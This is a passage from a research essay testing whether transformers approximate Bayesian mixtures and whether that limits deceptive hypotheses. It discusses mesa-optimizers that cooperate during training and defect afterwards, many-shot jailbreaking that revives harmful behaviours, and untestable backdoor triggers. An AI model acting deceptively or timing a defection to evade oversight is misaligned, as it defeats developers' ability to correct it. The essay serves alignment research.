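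The objective of such a search would still be to fit the context, so it would not extend across parameter updates. The danger would come from a candidate inside the search rather than the search itself, and the mixture bound can help against such a candidate.

A search over plans would make a bigger difference, because a planner scores possible outputs by their predicted consequences, so its objective can concern the future. If that objective extended past the next update, behaving well during training could help the planner achieve it. The other two conditions for deception could come from ordinary text, which describes how developers train models and usually freeze the weights before release.

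Hubinger and colleagues give a simple model of when training should favour a learned search. Training has P bits of optimization to spend on N situations that each need a different policy. Giving the network x bits of search at run time costs f(x) bits, and the rest is divided among the situations, so each situation receives

(P − f(x))/N + x.

If each bit of run-time search requires ten bits of training, so that f(x) = 10x, search works better than tuning fixed responses only when there are more than ten situations. Training for in-context learning often presents a new task in every sequence, so the number of situations, N, is very large. Under this model, we should therefore expect some kind of inner learning procedure, which is what the regression experiments found. In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues thought the closest existing research to producing mesa-optimizers was work on networks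 trained to learn new tasks.

The model doesn't predict what objective a learned search will have. Training to predict the next token of a fixed document rewards finding a good explanation of the text so far, and it is hard to see how it would reward plans that extend past an update. Hubinger and colleagues think objectives that extend that far would most plausibly arise when the training task requires planning across episodes. But they also note that predicting people may require something like human judgement, including motives, and that a network could reuse this machinery for its own optimization. Demski warns against assuming that mesa-optimizers won't arise in networks trained only to predict, because nobody has the formal tools to say when they do.

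If a planner arose, it might use a Bayesian mixture to predict the effects of its outputs. The mixture bound could then hold for the planner's beliefs without limiting how it acted on them. More accurate beliefs about when training had ended would make a deceptive planner better at choosing when to stop cooperating.

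## Evidence so far and the experiments that would decide

Dominance is easier to refute than to confirm. One pass through a network is enough to compute its total log loss on a text. If that loss exceeds the true source's by more than ln(1/w) on even one sequence, the network doesn't dominate the source with weight w. Confirming dominance would require checking every possible sequence. Most published tests compare a network's forecasts with a Bayesian predictor's on typical sequences, so they measure average fit rather than dominance.

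### The martingale test

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, found a way to test whether a model follows Bayes' rule without knowing its prior. Suppose a model is given 50 flips of a coin and assigns heads a probability of 60 percent on the next one. It then generates 25 more flips itself and makes a new forecast. The new forecast will vary from run to run, but if the model treats all flips as coming from one unknown coin and follows Bayes' rule, the new forecasts must average 60 percent, because the flips it generated carry no information about the coin. Statisticians call this the martingale property.

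Falck and colleagues ran the test on models from the GPT-3 to GPT-4 era, using 50 flips of coins with biases of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. When the models generated 25 flips, most stayed within the range expected of a Bayesian predictor, with GPT-4 the main exception. Departures were more frequent when the models generated 100 flips. With numbers drawn from a normal distribution, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed in the setting the paper highlights. Both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 failed on invented patient records written in words. The researchers concluded that their results falsified the hypothesis that in-context learning is Bayesian.

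That conclusion covers only Bayesian predictors for which the order of the data doesn't matter. A mixture could give half its weight to coins with a fixed bias and half to coins that slowly become more likely to land heads. This mixture would fail the test, but its total log loss on a fixed coin would be at most 0.69 nats higher than that of a mixture over fixed coins alone.

A predictor can also pass the test without having a mixture bound. Suppose it counts heads as 1 and tails as 0, and moves its forecast 5 percent of the way towards each new result. When the flips are sampled from its own forecasts, its average forecast after each flip equals the one before, so it passes. But on a real coin it never settles on the true bias, and it loses about 0.013 nats per flip more than the true hypothesis, or 128 nats over ten thousand flips.

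This predictor would also fail another of Falck and colleagues' checks. As a Bayesian sees more real flips, the sequences it generates should agree more closely on the coin's bias. For a fair coin, agreement between sequences from Llama 2 7B and GPT-3.5 improved more slowly than it would for a Bayesian, while Mistral 7B and the largest GPT-3 came closer to the Bayesian rate.

### Recovering a network's beliefs

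*What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?* (Aswadi, Ma and Wei, 2026) estimates a network's prior from data the network generates. A Bayes-filtered transformer is one trained on sequences whose hidden sources are each drawn from a known distribution. If such a network generates a long run of coin flips from an empty prompt, the share of heads shows which bias it has in effect sampled. The distribution of these shares over many runs estimates its implicit prior. Runs that start from a prompt estimate its implicit posterior given that prompt.

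For a network trained on coins with every bias equally likely, both distributions closely matched the exact ones. The method also recovered the right beliefs for networks trained on a few urns, regression tasks or Markov chains. As the number of training tasks grew, the networks again shifted from using stored tasks to using a general method. But on regression prompts from outside the training tasks, the recovered beliefs matched neither the stored tasks nor the general prior. Aswadi and colleagues don't know whether the network's beliefs differ there or the method fails. The method requires the generated data to behave in the long run as if their order didn't matter. Tests of a related condition on TabPFN, a transformer that makes predictions from tables of data, have been inconclusive.

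This is good evidence about large prior weights but provides little about small ones. A source with a weight of 2^(−20) would appear about once in a million runs. A deceptive hypothesis that starts deceiving only after the run ends would look honest whenever it appeared. An easier way to check a rare source is to feed the network sequences from it and add up the losses.

### Networks compared with exact mixtures

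Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025), in *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, trained small transformers on tasks with a known exact answer. In one task, each sequence reveals a random one-to-one mapping of 20 symbols, one pair at a time. The correct forecast for an input not yet seen in the sequence gives equal probability to every output that hasn't appeared. On 2,000 new sequences, the network's forecasts for these inputs diverged from the exact ones by an average of 0.0008 nats, or roughly 0.016 nats over a whole sequence.

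That is an excellent average fit, but it guarantees almost nothing for any single mapping. There are 20! mappings, about 2.4 × 10^18, so an exact mixture's limit for each is 42 nats. An approximate mixture adds ε/w to that limit, or about 4 × 10^16 nats. The network surely does far better than this larger limit, because it has learned a rule that treats all the symbols alike, but the average fit alone doesn't establish that.

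Agarwal and colleagues also looked inside the networks and found that the attention values lay along a simple curve, ordered by how uncertain the forecast should be. In a companion paper, *Gradient Dynamics of Attention* (2025), Agarwal, Dalal and Misra offer an explanation of how training produces such structure. Gradient descent moves attention towards positions whose values reduce the loss more than average, then adjusts those values to suit the positions that use them. They compare this process to a standard statistical method for fitting mixtures, but they present the comparison as an interpretation and don't prove that training reaches the exact Bayesian answer.

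Neither paper claims that transformers weigh whole classes of hypotheses against each other. Dalal, Misra and Parekh (2026), in *Bayesian Wind Tunnels for Model Selection*, tested whether they do. In one experiment, half of the sequences came from rotations of the numbers 0 to 15, which add the same amount to every input and wrap round after 15. The other half came from arbitrary one-to-one mappings of those numbers. After two pairs that fit the same rotation, the exact probability of the rotation class is 0.938, and after three it is 0.995.

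The researchers scored each network by comparing the entropy of its forecasts (how spread out they are) with the exact value. On rotations, the average error was 0.12 bits. This doesn't rule out hard selection, because a selector that treated the mapping as arbitrary after one pair, and as a rotation after two matching pairs, would average an error of about 0.10 bits.

Better evidence for averaging comes from mappings that undo themselves, so that if 3 goes to 7 then 7 goes to 3. The error on these was only 0.01 bits. The first time an input is a symbol that has already appeared as an output, the two classes are still nearly equally likely. A selector's entropy would be wrong by about a bit or more at that step, which alone would add roughly 0.07 bits to its average error over fifteen steps. So these networks seem to average over classes, at least when both classes are common.

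Dalal and colleagues also replaced the numbers with symbols whose order changed in every sequence, and gave the order at the start. The network's average error on rotations rose to 1.28 bits. A predictor that ignored rotations would have about the same error if rotations made up half of the test sequences. Making the network 112 times larger didn't help.

Each rotation accounted for 1/32 of the training sequences, so the exact mixture would lose at most 3.5 nats on it. A predictor that ignores rotations loses 30.7 nats. A source can therefore be common in training and still get almost no weight in the network if training doesn't find a way to compute its predictions. This is a stronger objection to equating prior weight with training frequency than a failure to learn rare sources would be.

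Dalal and colleagues also tested frontier language models on the same tasks. The models updated in roughly the right direction, but their errors were about 55 times as large as the specially trained network's. They call the 55-fold figure directional because it came from partial probabilities and few samples.

### A source that changes partway

Feder and Urbanke (2026), in *Learning Source Structure*, add up losses over whole sequences, which makes some of their tests close in form to the mixture bound. They trained one network on coins with a bias of either 0.2 or 0.8, and another on coins with any bias. Over 256 flips of the first kind of coin, the first network's total loss was 2.293 bits lower than the second's, almost exactly the 2.290-bit advantage that the narrower prior gives an exact mixture.

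They also changed a source mid-sequence. Each token encoded two independent quantities, each with its own table of probabilities for what came next. After 256 tokens, they replaced one table or both. The exact mixture assumes that the tables never change, so it recovers slowly as new evidence outweighs the old. The network's loss closely followed the mixture's through the jump and the slow decline. At token 1,024, replacing both tables still added 0.350 bits per token to the network's loss.

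Feder and Urbanke's test is the closest published test here to a turn, but the data changed while the hypotheses stayed the same. When a deceptive hypothesis turns, the data continue as before, and the mixture still contains the true hypothesis, which can take over. In this test, the mixture contained no hypothesis that predicted the change, so the bound gave no protection, and the network shared this weakness as well as the mixture's strengths.

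They also found that coverage depends on the network's size and training. When the pairing of quantities with tokens was hidden and changed from sequence to sequence, two-layer networks did slightly worse than a Bayesian predictor that ignored the pairing. Eight-layer networks with more training came within 0.003 bits per token of the exact mixture after 1,024 tokens. Feder and Urbanke caution that matching losses don't establish that a network computes Bayesian weights internally.

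### Language models on the output of random programs

All of these networks were tested on the kind of source they were trained on. In 2025, a theoretical computer scientist spent a week testing GPT-2 models, which had been trained on text, on 10,000 binary sequences generated by random short programs. These sequences approximate the distribution for which Solomonoff's predictor is ideal. The models read them as ones and zeros separated by commas.

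The GPT-2 models easily beat simple statistical predictors that had been trained on other sequences of the same kind. A transformer trained specifically on program outputs did best, but not by much, and it had completed only about a tenth of its intended training. Larger GPT-2 models weren't consistently better, though they seemed to do slightly better on long sequences.

The experimenter thought it unclear whether language models approximate Solomonoff induction or do something else that happens to work well on this task. One reader suggested that the result mainly shows how rich a language the model has for expressing patterns. On that view, even a search that guessed patterns at random until one fitted would favour simple patterns, because they can be expressed in more ways.

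The main result is an average over mostly short sequences, so it provides little evidence about dominance. Comparing a network's loss on each sequence with Solomonoff's limit of about L·ln 2 nats for the output of an L-bit program would test dominance over short programs. The experimenter compared the two only as a rough sanity check and warned that differences in how the sequences end made the comparison inexact.

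### Prior weights before and after safety training

Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, estimated prior weights from the way a model's forecasts improve with more examples. Their formula for the probability of the right answer after n examples is

(P₊^(Kn+1)·ρ₊ + P₋^(Kn+1)·ρ₋) / (P₊^(Kn)·ρ₊ + P₋^(Kn)·ρ₋).

Here ρ₊ is the prior weight of the right task and ρ₋ is the prior weight of the others. P₊ and P₋ are the probabilities that the right task and the others, respectively, give to the right answer. K measures how much the model learns from each example.

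Suppose each answer has a probability of 0.9 under the right task and 0.3 under the others, and K is 1. Each example then triples the odds in favour of the right task. If its prior odds are 1 to 1,000, it becomes more likely than not after seven examples, and if they are 1 to a million, after only thirteen.

If safety training only lowers the prior weight of a harmful behaviour, a prompt with enough examples of that behaviour will bring it back. Researchers call this many-shot jailbreaking. A mixture limits the damage from deceptive hypotheses because it never quite abandons a hypothesis that fits, but for the same reason it also preserves hypotheses that developers want to remove.

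Arora and colleagues fitted the formula to Llama 3.1 8B before and after instruction tuning. The tuned version had lower prior weights for harmful behaviours, but those behaviours still became dominant with enough examples. In small networks trained on five equally common sources, the fitted priors were roughly equal, as they should be. Further training on one source eventually shifted the prior sharply towards it, though larger networks needed more training before this happened. Training on pairs of preferred and rejected outputs also changed what the networks predicted within each source.

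On the small networks, the formula extrapolated from the first 5 percent of the data better than three non-Bayesian curves did. On seven instruction-tuned language models, most differences between the curves were not statistically significant. Arora and colleagues don't claim to have proved that language models are Bayesian.

The fits also provide little evidence about dominance because they average over many prompts, so one disastrous forecast late in a prompt would barely affect them. The number K is also a problem. It allows for examples that contain several tokens, but it would equally absorb a tendency to count evidence too heavily, and that tendency would make a model behave more like a selector.

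### Varying how common a source is

To separate the accounts, researchers need networks trained from scratch on sources of known frequency. The most direct experiment varies w, a source's share of the training sequences, and plots the network's total excess loss on that source against ln(1/w). An exact mixture's excess loss stays on or below the line of slope 1 through the origin.

The sources need careful design, because if a rare source resembles common ones, their combined weight will keep the loss well below the line whatever the mechanism. One solution is to give a rare source and a common one the same first 200 symbols. After that, the rare source always continues with a symbol that the common one gives probability 0.1. The mixture's loss should then be almost exactly ln(1/w).

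With only one such rival, a hard selector would also stay close to the line, because it switches as soon as the rare source becomes the most probable. It rises far above the line when there are about 1/w rivals, all nearly as common as the true source, that go wrong one after another, starting with the most common.

| Share of training, w | Appearances in 2^26 sequences | Mixture's limit (nats) | Selector, one rival | Selector, 1/w − 1 rivals |
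|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/32 | 2.1 million | 3.5 | 4.6 | 71 |
| 1/1024 | 65,536 | 6.9 | 9.2 | 2,400 |
| 2^(−20) | 64 | 13.9 | 16.1 | 2.4 million |

The last cell would need a context of over a million tokens, but the middle row is within reach of a small network.

In a regression version of the experiment, w is the share of training sequences that use one particular set of coefficients. A least-squares learner should give a flat line as w varies, because ridge regression does not depend on w. Its limit depends on the size and number of the coefficients, so in the earlier example with ten coefficients it stays at 39.5 nats whether w is 1/32 or 2^(−20). Doubling the number of coefficients, with inputs and coefficients of the same typical size, doubles the limit to about 79 nats.

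A network that only approximates a mixture could also rise above the line at small w, because its extra loss can be as large as ε/w. Training the network for longer could distinguish this from selection, since better training should pull an approximate mixture back towards the line, while a true selector would stay above it.

### Planting turns

The second experiment trains a network on one honest source and 63 deceptive ones. All of them produce the same symbols at first, but each deceptive source switches to false symbols at its own step. The sources are nearly equally common, though the honest one is slightly rarer than the rest. The researchers then feed the network the honest sequence and record its loss at each turn.

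A mixture loses about 4.2 nats in total, whatever the order of the turns. A selector's errors depend on the order, as in the earlier example of a thousand deceivers. It makes 63 completely wrong forecasts if the deceptive sources turn in order from most to least common, one if that order is reversed, and an average of 4.7 if the order is random. Training several networks with different orders would therefore show whether they pick one source or average over them, even if the total loss in any one order was ambiguous.

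A fixed blend of strategies, like the formula that fitted Wurgaft and colleagues' networks, would keep losing at every step after its main strategy failed. A least-squares learner wouldn't represent the sources separately, so the order of their frequencies should barely affect it.

The experiment should also include a harder version, which matters most for the bound. In this version, the whole family of 64 sources makes up only a millionth of the training data, and its sequences start with a distinctive opening. After reading the opening, an exact mixture should lose the same 4.2 nats as before. A trained network might do much worse on such rare sequences, even if it passes the easier version.

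### Leaving sources out

The third experiment tests sources that never appeared in training. Suppose a network was trained only on coins with biases of 0.2 and 0.8, and now reads flips of a fair coin. A mixture of the two training coins swings between them and can't settle on 0.5. Its loss is about 0.22 nats per flip higher than that of a predictor that knows the coin is fair, or around 57 nats over 256 flips. A learned optimizer that estimates the bias from the data would bring its loss per flip down towards the minimum. A selector would do whatever its best available procedure does.

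Feder and Urbanke's networks behaved like mixtures in a test of this kind. The researchers scrambled the token labels so that the true source was no longer in the training family. Theory predicted that the exact mixture's excess loss would then level off at about 2.24 bits per token. After 1,024 tokens, the mixture's excess loss was 2.30 bits per token and the network's was 2.31. Raventós and colleagues' networks, by contrast, succeeded on new tasks once training was diverse enough. The experiment therefore also needs to vary the number of training sources, and its result would apply only to networks trained on a similar range of sources.

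### Repeating the tests after fine-tuning

Fine-tuning could change only the weights of the hypotheses, or it could also change the hypotheses themselves. In the first case, the total loss on a source rises by a limited amount. If fine-tuning cuts a source's weight from 2^(−10) to 2^(−20), the upper bound on that loss rises by 6.9 nats. If each example supplies half a nat of evidence, making up the lost weight takes about fourteen more examples. After that, the loss per symbol should be the same as before.

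If fine-tuning damages the network's ability to predict the source, the loss per symbol stays higher however many examples the prompt contains. If the network is a selector, its behavior would change little until fine-tuning altered which procedure ranked first, and then it would change suddenly. For a least-squares learner, fine-tuning might move the starting coefficients or change how strongly the learner penalizes large ones, so the effect should depend on how far the new starting coefficients are from the true rule.

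Most people use language models that have had such further training, so a bound that held only for the original network would be of limited practical use. Falck and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning may explain why GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did worse than GPT-3 on their coin test.

### Intervening on the weights

In the fifth experiment, researchers would look for the mixture weights inside the network and change them. They would first train a probe to read the log-odds between two sources from the network's internal activity. As with von Oswald and colleagues' probes, this alone wouldn't show that the network uses the information. They would then alter the activity to raise the log-odds by a chosen amount, and compare the new forecasts with those Bayes' rule gives.

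Suppose the sources are coins with biases of 0.7 and 0.4, and the evidence so far is evenly balanced. Adding two nats to the log-odds in favour of the first coin should raise its weight from 0.5 to 0.88 and the mixture's forecast of heads from 0.55 to 0.66. Later flips should then add to the altered log-odds as if the extra evidence were real. A selector's forecast would stay at 0.7 or 0.4 until the change reversed which coin was favoured, and then jump to the other value. In a least-squares learner, the relevant activity would represent fitted coefficients, and changing it would shift each forecast in proportion to the input.

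The intervention has to last beyond one token, because a transformer can recompute its estimate from earlier tokens at each new position, which might undo the change. Researchers may need to change the stored information at every position that later tokens use. They also need to test different positions separately, because Daniels and colleagues found that one network used separate circuits for the first and second items after a label.

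The same method could reveal whether a network keeps very small weights on hypotheses. Bfloat16, a number format common in neural networks, stores only two or three significant digits, so it rounds 1 − 2^(−20) to 1. A network that stored the leading hypothesis's weight directly in this format could lose the alternative's weight. A network that stored log-odds would keep it, because the alternative's log-odds would be about −13.9, which bfloat16 can represent closely. Before a turn, the two networks would make practically identical forecasts, but only the second could recover as a mixture does.

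Internal evidence is also the best way to extend these results to untested sequences. Ten thousand successful turns show only that a network recovers on similar sequences. If researchers understood the mechanism well enough to show that it updates log-odds correctly on any input, they would have grounds to expect recovery on untested sequences too.

### When the accounts make the same predictions

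These experiments are hard to design mainly because linear tasks with normally distributed coefficients and noise don't separate the accounts. Ridge regression gives the exact Bayesian forecast on these tasks, so a latent-hypothesis network, a learned optimizer that finishes its fit, and a selector that picks ridge regression with the right penalty would all give the same answers. Much of the early evidence comes from such tasks.

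A different prior can separate Bayesian inference from ridge regression. Suppose there is one coefficient, which is either −1 or +1 with equal probability, and noise with variance 1. The input is 1 and the observed target is 3. The Bayesian estimate of the coefficient is 0.995, since it can't exceed 1. Ridge regression with a penalty of strength 1 gives 1.5. If a network trained on this task gave estimates near 0.995, it would be following the real prior, and least squares alone couldn't explain those estimates.

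Researchers should also record the whole forecast, not just its average. Aswadi and colleagues give a two-coefficient example in which quite different priors lead to forecasts with the same average, although one forecast has a single cluster of likely values and the other has two. Log loss can distinguish these forecasts, but squared error can't because it scores only the average.

A network may fail at a late turn because it has never seen a context that long, even if its weights are correct, so each test needs a control sequence of the same length without a turn. Behavioural tests also can't separate some accounts. A network that weights its learning procedures by Bayes' rule is a Bayesian mixture, so the algorithm-selection and latent-hypothesis accounts then describe the same predictor, and the bound doesn't depend on which description is right.

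### Evidence about an objective

These five experiments measure how the network's forecasts respond to evidence about the source. They don't test whether the network has an objective of its own, so a network with the kind of hidden exception described in the last section could pass all five.

Evidence that the network has an objective would have to link its outputs to their consequences. Researchers could look for cases where the network's internal estimate of the next token is accurate but its output is not, and test whether the gap depends on what the false output would achieve. They could also vary signs that training has ended, or that nobody is watching, while keeping the next token equally predictable. In ordinary text, such signs can be real evidence about what a writer would say next, so the comparison would need documents in which experimenters had removed that connection.

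A good first step would be to train some networks with a known hidden objective and others without one, then check whether the methods can distinguish them. Even if they can, this test would not cover triggers that no tester can produce, such as the factors of RSA-2048. Evidence about those would have to come from analyzing the weights to determine what the network would do on inputs that testers cannot give it.
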